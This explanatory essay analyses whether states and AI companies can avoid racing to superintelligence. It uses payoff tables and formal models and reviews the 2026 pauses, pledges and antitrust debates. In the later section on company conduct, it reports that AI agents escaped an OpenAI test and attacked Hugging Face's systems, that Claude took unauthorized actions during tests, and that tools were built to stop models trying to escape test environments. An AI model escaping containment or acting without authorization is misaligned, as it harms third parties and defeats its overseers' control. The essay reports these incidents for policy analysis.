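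Now suppose everyone thinks AI is less dangerous. The risk of extinction is 10% if you build first, 20% if the rival does, and 5% if neither rushes. The values of the outcomes stay the same.

| Your payoff, lower danger | Rival restrains | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You restrain | 0.7125 | 0.4 |
| You rush | 0.9 | 0.65 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by rushing, whether the other restrains itself (0.9 against 0.7125) or rushes (0.65 against 0.4). Both therefore rush and get 0.65 each, although they would each get 0.7125 if both restrained themselves. Only the perceived danger has changed. A 10% chance that everyone dies would be intolerable in almost any other industry, but on these values it is low enough to make each country want to rush.

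So alarm can strengthen people's wish for restraint, and it can also change the game if the people who decide share that alarm. If they don't, penalties can still change the game. In the second table, a penalty for rushing above about 0.19 would make restraint the best reply to restraint, and one above 0.25 would make it the best reply to anything. But a government can only penalize rushing that it detects, which is one reason an agreement would need verification.

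The danger could also be great enough to make restraint the only equilibrium. Carlsmith suggests this might happen if one side's rush adds to the risk from the other's. In the high-danger game, suppose that if both countries rush, both build superintelligence, and humanity survives only if both succeed at alignment. If their chances of success are independent, the chance of survival is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Even with an order worth 0.75 on average, rushing then has an expected value of only 0.15, less than the 0.2 from letting the rival rush alone.

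The game is a stag hunt only if the players have some tolerance of the rival as well as a fear of AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind. Suppose you consider the rival's order as bad as extinction, and so value a shared order at only 0.5. Even with the original risks of 50%, 60% and 10%, rushing alone is now worth 0.5 and mutual restraint 0.45. Since rushing is also the best reply to rushing, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

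### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that can sacrifice safety for speed as they compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

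Suppose *n* teams are competing and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains about ε*se*/μ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and its AI is now less safe in those cases, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or never start if that number is 1 or more.

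With two teams, μ = 1 and the highest enmity (*e* = 1), each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, but it would be 0.5 if both were completely safe. With five such teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, they take no risks.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk of disaster rises when teams know each other's capabilities. The leader then cuts safety only enough to stay ahead of the second team, so it takes the most risk when its lead is small. Averaged over all possible leads, two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 1 have a 67% chance of disaster instead of 50%. This is a problem for proposals that rivals open their laboratories to each other, although the paper also notes that secrecy can undermine the trust that agreements need.

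The teams in this model can only choose how careful to be while they race. Even when enmity is at its highest, teams consider a rival's success no worse than a disaster, and a team that takes full precautions has no chance of causing a disaster. Studying whether states would prefer not to race at all requires a model in which they can pause.

### Four worlds for two states

Roussel and colleagues provide such a model. In it, a leading state and a lagging one each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. The result depends on five quantities:

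- Δ, the leader's lead in capability, which is 0 if the two states are level.
- *W*, the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, so *W* = 1 means that the winner takes everything.
- *C*, the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, relative to the value of a safe win. It can exceed 1, and both states pay it whichever of them built the system.
- σ, the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When σ is small, a slight lead almost guarantees victory.
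- *s*, the chance that the winner's system stays under control, which is 1 if the winner paused and 0.85 if it raced.

The last figure means that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. This number is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues based on surveys of AI researchers, none of which gave 15% directly. Median forecasts of extinction are often around 5%, but in one survey of over 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. In an earlier survey, the estimated total risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31%.

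A state's expected payoff is its chance of winning times [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*], plus its chance of losing times [*s*′(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*′)*C*], where *s* is its own safety level and *s*′ is its rival's. Racing speeds up a state as much as an extra 0.15 of capability would. If the rivals are equally capable and σ = 0.1, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

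By comparing the payoffs from racing and pausing, one can work out how large *C* must be before a state prefers to pause. Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. A state will then pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ (*W*/(1 − *s*)) × (1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/σ)) × *q* − 1,

and it will pause even beside a racing rival if

*C* ≥ (*sW*/(1 − *s*)) × (e^((1 − *s*)/σ) − 1) × *q* − 1.

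(The upright e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.) The two states are in one of four worlds, depending on which of these thresholds they pass.

| World | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Preemption | Both race |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

Trust is essentially a stag hunt. Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma but also covers cases in which the states don't prefer a mutual pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, and the laggard uses the pause to try to overtake it.

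Roussel and colleagues say that Preemption dominates when the states are nearly level, because a little extra speed changes the result most then. Here are the thresholds that the two formulas give for *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, first for level rivals and then for a lead of 0.2, slightly more than racing can make up.

| *C* needed for a state to pause | Level rivals | Leader by 0.2 | Laggard by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
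| If the rival pauses | 1.6 | Any value | 3.6 |
| Even if the rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

If a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good, evenly matched rivals are in Trust, where they may pause together but may also end up racing. With a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's best reply is to pause too, so the race is no longer stable. If the catastrophe is only twice as bad as a safe win is good, evenly matched rivals are still in Trust, but a lead of 0.2 puts them in Subversion, where the laggard races whatever the leader does. A lead makes mutual racing less likely to last, but it can also rule out a pause that evenly matched rivals could have kept.

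Two other changes make pausing easier. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, level rivals can sustain a mutual pause once *C* reaches about 0.8 instead of 1.6. If σ doubles to 0.2, they can also sustain one at about 0.8, and each will pause alone at 2.2 instead of 8.9, because racing no longer raises its chance of winning as much.

The paper shows that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. It doesn't show that this is true for the United States or China, since nobody has measured *C* or *W* for either country. Roussel and colleagues concede that there currently appears to be limited room for a moratorium, but think it is growing. As evidence that governments now fear AI more, they cite the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk in 2023 and the safety institutes founded afterwards. Signing a declaration requires little of a government, though. Much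 of their other evidence, such as opinion polls, concerns how likely people think a disaster is, which the model holds fixed at 15%.

The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. Readers can check the algebra, so the affiliation matters more for the choice of assumptions. The paper assumes that a state that pauses runs no risk of losing control, even if it later wins, which strongly favors a moratorium. Carlsmith's example left a 10% risk. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge several limitations: real states would choose repeatedly, there may be more than two of them, they may disagree about the danger, and their leaders face elections.

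Repeated choices could encourage restraint, because each state can foresee that if it speeds up, its rival can do the same. But this threat weakens near the end of the race. If the last step gives one side a superintelligence, the other may have no later chance to retaliate.

### What the winner would get

The value of *W* depends on whether the first to build superintelligence would gain power over everyone else. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as proficient as the most competent people in every cognitive domain. Supporters of racing expect AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this for several reasons.

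This kind of advantage may depend on how far ahead the winner is. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that has only today's systems but do little against a rival one step behind. Large leads may be hard to get, because catching up tends to be easier than pushing the frontier forward, and a follower can train its own model on the leader's outputs. Spies may also steal the leader's model. AI companies' security is generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, and stopping a determined state requires a higher level. A rival that expects to be dominated might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

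The main counterargument is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors so quickly that a small lead becomes an enormous one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such hurried progress would also make loss of control more likely, and a developer can't dominate the world with a system it doesn't control. This is a good reason to expect less from winning, but it only persuades people who take loss of control seriously. Theft and sabotage are better arguments to offer sceptics, but they also weaken the case for relying on a cautious leader, which can't count on having any lead to use for safety work if a rival can steal its model.

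Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make their argument with a series of payoff tables, in which only the order of the numbers matters. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma where racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraining alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because a race raises so many risks at once, including nuclear war. They then lower racing alone from 4 to 3 because winning may not bring domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

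This is true only in a strict sense. With these payoffs, a country whose rival restrains gets 3 whether it races or not, and a country whose rival races gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining, so a country with any doubt about its rival should still race. For the game to be a stag hunt, racing alone would have to pay a little less than 3. There is a case for that, since extinction could be far worse than losing to a rival, a possibility that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention but leave out of their numbers. They also rely on the idea that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race, which no fixed payoff table can capture.

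The lower-danger game above stops being a prisoner's dilemma once a government values its rival's order at least nine-tenths as much as its own, assuming it still values a shared order at the average of the two. So a government can come to prefer mutual restraint because it fears AI more or because it fears its rival's victory less.

### People can race without a reason to

Companies and governments might misjudge their own interests. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that many people could be building AI very fast even if that isn't the best selfish strategy. She imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. The fact that other cities are pulling in horses gives a city little reason to want the biggest one.

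Grace thinks the distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing large risks on others and giving up on coordination. Both justifications require the incentives to favour racing. If they don't, rivals may be open to persuasion. The Trojan horse comparison works best when the danger is the same whoever brings the horse in. If a rival's horse could also destroy your city, keeping your own gates shut won't save you, and you may prefer to open a horse of your own under guard. That was the reason to rush if the rival rushes in Carlsmith's example.

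It is also far from clear, according to Rendall and colleagues, that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the story of such a race almost entirely to people associated with the United States, and they note that Washington has loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. Public behaviour is weak evidence of what a secretive government is planning. But in the high-danger game, a 46% chance of Chinese restraint would be enough to make American restraint worthwhile, so assuming a race without evidence could be a very serious mistake.

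Carlsmith warns that this assumption can also be self-fulfilling, because a country that treats its rival's defection as obvious will defect, giving the rival good reason to do the same. This danger is greatest in a stag hunt, where the rival might otherwise have cooperated. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two competing companies and likewise finds that both pacing and racing can be equilibria.

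*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race. Paired participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

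Players didn't choose the safe option more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general taste for risk didn't predict their choices. They were substantially more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so, and those who had fallen behind tended to choose it more than those who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses, after the data failed to support their preregistered hypotheses, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only some of their models. The setback in the game also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas extinction would hurt everyone. Still, if leaders react more to their rivals than to the size of the danger, warning them about the danger may influence them less than the payoff tables suggest, and seeing a rival hold back first may influence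 them more.

### When the players differ

The hopeful result so far assumes that both players agree on the risks. Suppose you believe the high risks in the first table, but your rival believes the lower ones in the second. Your rival will rush whatever you do. If you know this, your best response is to rush too, for a payoff of 0.35, so you both lose the cooperative outcome of the stag hunt even though only one of you doubts the high risks.

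An agreement could still rescue them, because the rival also prefers mutual restraint to a mutual rush, by 0.7125 to 0.65. But that preference weakens as the rival perceives less danger. If it thinks there is no danger, mutual restraint and a mutual rush are both worth 0.75 to it, and it will refuse an agreement if delay has any disadvantage. As perceived danger falls, a player first needs only reassurance, later needs an enforceable agreement, and finally wants no agreement. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers, who have no experience of superintelligence, are likely to dismiss it as science fiction.

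Someone can also take the danger seriously but think it comes mainly from other people's AI. In the high-danger game, suppose you put the risk at 60% if your rival builds first and 20% if you do. Rushing alone is then worth 0.8 to you, and mutual restraint is worth 0.675. With the other numbers unchanged, you will rush against a restrained rival whenever you think your own risk is below 32.5%, however deadly you think the rival's AI would be. The leaders of both countries may believe that they are the safer builder, though they can't both be right.

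Fear of misaligned AI can even become an argument for racing. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner recommended that the United States compete fiercely, partly because a healthy lead would let it spend time on alignment when it mattered most. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed Washington would use its lead this way and that China would wait while it did. If China's leaders reason as he does, both countries will race so that they can be careful later, and neither may get far enough ahead to do so.

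Trust is harder to establish among more countries. Suppose that five countries are in the high-danger game, and that one country rushing is enough to spoil the benefits of restraint for the rest. To hold back, each country then needs to see at least a 46% chance that all four others will too. If their choices are independent, it must think each of them is about 82% likely to do so. That confidence is much easier to reach if the five can watch each other, or if some are too far behind to matter. Few actors are near the frontier today, which makes restraint easier, but this may not last.

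### The most optimistic builder decides for everyone

Even without rivalry, actors who all want the best for humanity might build superintelligence too soon. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing aerosols. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, lowering the temperature for everyone.

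This problem is called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that *N* actors each estimate the value of a project, such as switching on a new AI system, and each goes ahead if its own estimate is positive. The estimates are right on average, but each contains an independent random error. If the project is harmful and each actor has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a true value of −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, *p* is about 16%. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is then about 50% with four actors, 58% with five and 97% with twenty.

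Nobody in this model is greedy or afraid of a rival, so better incentives would not prevent the mistake. This seriously weakens the claim that humanity could have controlled development if it wanted to. Every developer could sincerely want to wait until superintelligence is safe, and the one that most overestimates its own safety work would still go ahead. Rendall and colleagues apply the curse to AI in this way, and cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

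Few of those programmes could have come close to building superintelligence, and developers tend to make the same errors because they read the same research and hire from the same laboratories. Both facts reduce the chance that one developer is wrong while the others are right. But the frontier developers able to go ahead are likely to be more optimistic than experts as a whole, because people who think superintelligence is too dangerous to build mostly don't found companies to build it. Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar worry about letting only those capable of carrying out a project vote on it.

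The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when a project needs everyone's consent, because any one actor can then block it. Examples include treaties that all signatories must ratify and the vetoes of the UN Security Council. Both versions apply to AI, since one developer may be enough to build a superintelligence and one powerful state may be enough to block a ban on it.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that their advice to act alone less often might have done harm in the past. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't, and much of what people now regard as progress began with someone defying the majority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, takes up this admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be more memorable than failures. For superintelligence,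 another answer is that a society can benefit on balance from people who act alone only if it survives their mistakes.

A developer that is the only one to think its system is safe could share its evidence with the others and see whether they still disagree. It could also treat their caution as evidence against its own judgement. In one version of the model, where projects are as likely to be good as bad, two actors should each go ahead only if they estimate the value at 0.54 or more, and four actors only at 1 or more. Or the developer could accept a majority vote, which does almost as well in the model as knowing the project's true value. But a vote doesn't stop an outlier who ignores the result. Laws can bind such outliers within a country, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone defers to national law, the same problem arises between countries, because the country with the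 most favourable view of the project is the one most likely to allow it.

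## Whether competing companies can hold themselves back

In April 2026 Grace asked why Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who all warn of the danger, don't agree to pause. She points out that they are rich, powerful and used to getting difficult things done, and that one of them was on a world champion team at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. Grace thinks they could probably win over the other people they needed and work out how to verify and police a pause. Those people include China's leader, and she questions whether he is really beyond reason and incentives, and whether the four have nothing he wants.

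Five months later the four came closer to an agreement than before. Amodei called on AI companies to slow down together, and *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed variations of his proposal within hours. By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had each slowed some of their own work, but the companies had announced no joint slowdown.

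### What helps rivals cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identified five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety:

- High trust: each company expects the others to do their part.
- Shared upside: everyone gains a lot if everyone cooperates.
- Low exposure: a company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
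- Low advantage: a company gains little by defecting while the others cooperate.
- Shared downside: everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

Trust corresponds to the probability *p* in the high-danger game above, and each of the other factors corresponds to one of the payoffs in its table. If restraining alone were worth 0.3 instead of 0.2, a player would need to be only 22% confident that its rival would restrain itself, rather than 46%. So a company may need much less trust in its rivals if something limits its losses from slowing down alone, such as customers who stay with it.

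Askell and colleagues, who were all affiliated with OpenAI, assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They admit this may be wrong, because a later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They consider this a worst case, not a plausible one, and warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

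### How dangerous AI must be before two companies slow down

We can't tell from the five factors how much shared downside is enough to make companies hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, answers this for two companies that care only about profit.

At every moment, each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate *g*, between 0 and 1, as people learn to make AI safe. Disaster is impossible while the more capable company's AI is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. The risk of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, may grow as the gap between capability and safety widens.

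A company's profits grow at rate α for each unit of capability it adds, and shrink at a smaller rate β for each unit its rival adds. If both race, each company's profits grow at α − β. If both pace, keeping exactly level with the threshold, profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but there is no risk of disaster.

Suppose both companies start at the threshold and the hazard above it is a constant λ. A stream of profit that starts at 1, grows at rate *x* and loses value with time at a discount rate *r* is worth 1/(*r* − *x*). The hazard works like extra discounting. Pacing forever is therefore worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) to each company, and racing forever is worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ). Pacing is at least as good if

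λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the companies give up by pacing. If *g* = 0.5 and α − β = 0.1, they do at least as well by pacing as by racing once λ reaches 0.05, which is about a 5% chance of disaster per year if time is measured in years. When the hazard rises with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.

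Fudenberg and Koh prove that pacing can be an equilibrium above this same hazard cutoff. The chance to race alone while the other company paces doesn't raise the cutoff, because the other company would see the change immediately and could race too, leaving the first with no lasting lead. Below the cutoff, either company would do better to race forever, whatever its rival did, so permanent pacing can't be an equilibrium.

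Racing remains an equilibrium until the effective hazard exceeds a second cutoff, (1 − *g*)α. If your rival always races and has already caught up with you, slowing down doesn't reduce the risk, because your rival will cross the threshold anyway. If you are ahead, you can delay the risk by staying at the threshold until your rival catches up, but this is worth the growth you give up only if the effective hazard is above the second cutoff.

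If we assume, for illustration, that *g* = 0.5, α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and *r* = 0.15, the cutoffs are 0.05 and 0.15.

| Hazard per year | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Equilibria if each sees the other's progress | Longest delay in seeing it that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 12.5 | 10 | Racing | None |
| 0.06 | 9.1 | 10 | Racing or pacing | 1 year |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 10 | Racing or pacing | 5.8 years |
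| 0.20 | 4 | 10 | Pacing | Any |

Grace's suggestion that the executives talk would help most at hazards of 0.06 and 0.10, where both companies prefer pacing but may race because each expects the other to. At 0.03 they have no reason to agree to pace, since each makes more money in a race.

A high hazard isn't always enough to make companies pause, because safety may already be too far behind. With a hazard of 0.10, two equally capable companies above the threshold will pause if safety would catch up within about 3.2 years. If it would take longer, they keep racing, because the AI they already have stays dangerous throughout the pause while their profits stop growing. So companies can wait too long to start pacing. Faster safety research shortens the wait and lowers both cutoffs, to 0.02 and 0.06 if *g* were 0.8.

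The last column of the table shows why secrecy matters. AI companies have unreleased models, so a rival may not notice for some time that a company has sped up. Meanwhile, that company can build a lead, which it keeps after the rival responds. The closer the hazard is to the lower cutoff, the shorter the delay that makes cheating worthwhile. With any delay, mutual racing is also an equilibrium at every level of hazard, at least in the weaker sense of equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh use for this case.

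Real delays can last for months. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, cites Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. With the numbers above, a four-month delay would rule out pacing only if the hazard were below about 0.053. But nobody has measured these numbers for real companies, and the calculation assumes that AI is harmless until it is released. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, reports that when about 1,200 AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test in July 2026, roughly 95% were running on an internal research model.

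Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could reveal their internal progress through outside evaluators, which would shorten the delay. But their model has only two companies, and both know the hazard. A third company that estimated the hazard at 0.03 would race regardless, and that company alone could push AI past the threshold.

### What the companies have promised and done

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Many thousands of people signed, including Musk. No leading developer announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company that year. According to Inc. Russia, Altman complained that the letter missed most of the technical nuance and didn't explain where a pause was needed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*,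 still thinks a pause made little sense then, because researchers couldn't have learned much about controlling dangerous models from such weak ones. So rivalry may not be why the letter failed, since two of the most important developers didn't think the danger called for a pause yet.

Anthropic's own pledge is a better test of rivalry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy publicly committed it to pause development, regardless of what others did, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, before it had to keep that promise, mainly on the grounds that the risk depends on all frontier developers and that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Under the new policy, it would delay only while it had a significant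 lead, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead.

Later proposals relied more on other companies or governments. In June 2026, Anthropic asked for an option to pause, on terms that Tech Trenches describes as a pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same. In Granovetter's threshold model, a developer that waits for all the others will never be the first to slow down. A few days later, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organization that could slow frontier development when needed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. In July, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that Fudenberg and Koh list with 1,386 signatories. They urged the US government to support international work on the tools for slowing AI down. They also mentioned "intense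 competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports.

Companies stopped work only after accidents. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in July attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Holland & Knight reports that OpenAI then paused work on its next-generation model, along with reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had also paused 25% of its production engineering projects to work on security.

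Anthropic's models had also taken unauthorized actions during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, assigned pretraining researchers to safeguards, and temporarily stopped developing new product features. Teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous work. Fortune (2026) adds that both OpenAI and Anthropic built tools to stop their models automatically. OpenAI's tool triggers a pause if staff can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes, and Anthropic's blocks a model that seems to be trying to escape its test environment.

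These pauses show that a frontier developer can stop important work for a while and still compete. They are weaker evidence that companies can coordinate, because each company was repairing its own systems after its own accidents, and neither had made its pause depend on the other's.

No accident prompted Anthropic's next delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said that this freed staff for security work, that they had fixed over 18,000 security issues, and that he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models.

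Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that help from AI was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. But Amodei recommends that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days. If a company produces a new frontier model every four months, 14 days is about an eighth of the cycle, and 60 to 90 days is half to three-quarters of it. During either wait, companies can still use older models for this research.

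### What restraint cost, and who followed

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one, and that the company decides for itself when its security is good enough. Anthropic also decides which research counts as capabilities research, which has to wait 14 days, and which counts as safety research, which doesn't. Meanwhile, it kept selling new models, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models ten days before its shares began trading in November.

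Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic did delay something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where false statements carry legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Yet the shares rose by about 7% when Amodei's essay brought the delay to public attention. An index provider was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay. If investors do think a six-week delay costs Anthropic very little, critics can call the delay a gesture that required little sacrifice. But such a low cost would also mean that exposure is low, in Askell and colleagues' sense, and that rivals could afford a similar delay.

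In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman say the company's September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but OpenAI gives no figure. They complain that they make important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and they want common standards so that caution doesn't put a company at a disadvantage. This is close to what one would expect from Fudenberg and Koh's model when a company can't see what its rivals are doing.

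Altman and Brockman published their post on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. They propose limits on how far AI may surpass people, and these limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. Before crossing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. For the first threshold, this would mainly mean showing that people can still monitor the model. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) notes that the plan builds on an essay Pachocki published eight days earlier.

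OpenAI favours measuring capability with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. It has begun to publish its own perplexity results over time, although they are commercially sensitive. If others did the same, companies would notice sooner when a rival sped up. However, the results are comparable only if everyone tests on the same text in the same way, and someone would have to check that a company hadn't left out its best model. Perplexity also doesn't directly measure how dangerous a model is.

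So far, rivals have been more willing to copy measures that make development visible than measures that slow it down. Anthropic committed in September to admitting embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. But OpenAI didn't announce a matching delay or a 14-day wait when it published its post. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, also says neither company has given evaluators the full access an employee would have, partly to protect its intellectual property. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, visibility makes pacing easier to sustain, so it may make sense to copy visibility measures first. It is too early to tell whether slower development will follow.

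Google and Meta have done less in public than OpenAI and Anthropic. Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, endorsed a version of Amodei's proposal, and OpenAI's top lobbyist said in September that his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. But Google does not seem to have announced a pause like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not endorse the call to slow down. He argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. Comparing AI to cars, he said that refusing to sell faster cars until they are safe is very different from giving up on making better ones.

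Zuckerberg's argument works for dangers that customers can notice and that mostly affect them. Askell and colleagues argue that it may fail for AI because customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and because some of the harm falls on people who never bought it. For example, Hugging Face suffered an attack during another organization's internal test, and customers couldn't have prevented it by choosing a different chatbot.

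Amodei hopes that rivals who don't want to slow down can be drawn into what he calls a race to the top, in which a company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to attract staff and customers. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He claims that other companies almost always become much more interested in a practice once a few recruits have named it. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. thezvi makes the same point more critically. He argues that rivals copy Anthropic's racing as well as its safety practices, which does more harm than good if those practices aren't good enough to control superintelligence.

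### Whether competition law stands in the way

Competition law might make even executives who fully trusted each other hesitate to sign an agreement to slow down. The Sherman Act, the basic American competition law, restricts agreements between competitors to reduce output, and Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a slowdown agreement as restricting output or slowing innovation. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about an exemption broad enough to let them coordinate a slowdown.

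Several current and former officials think the companies don't need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered to meet with any frontier laboratory that has a concern. He and other experts have pointed to a 2014 government statement that allows competitors to share information about cyberattacks.

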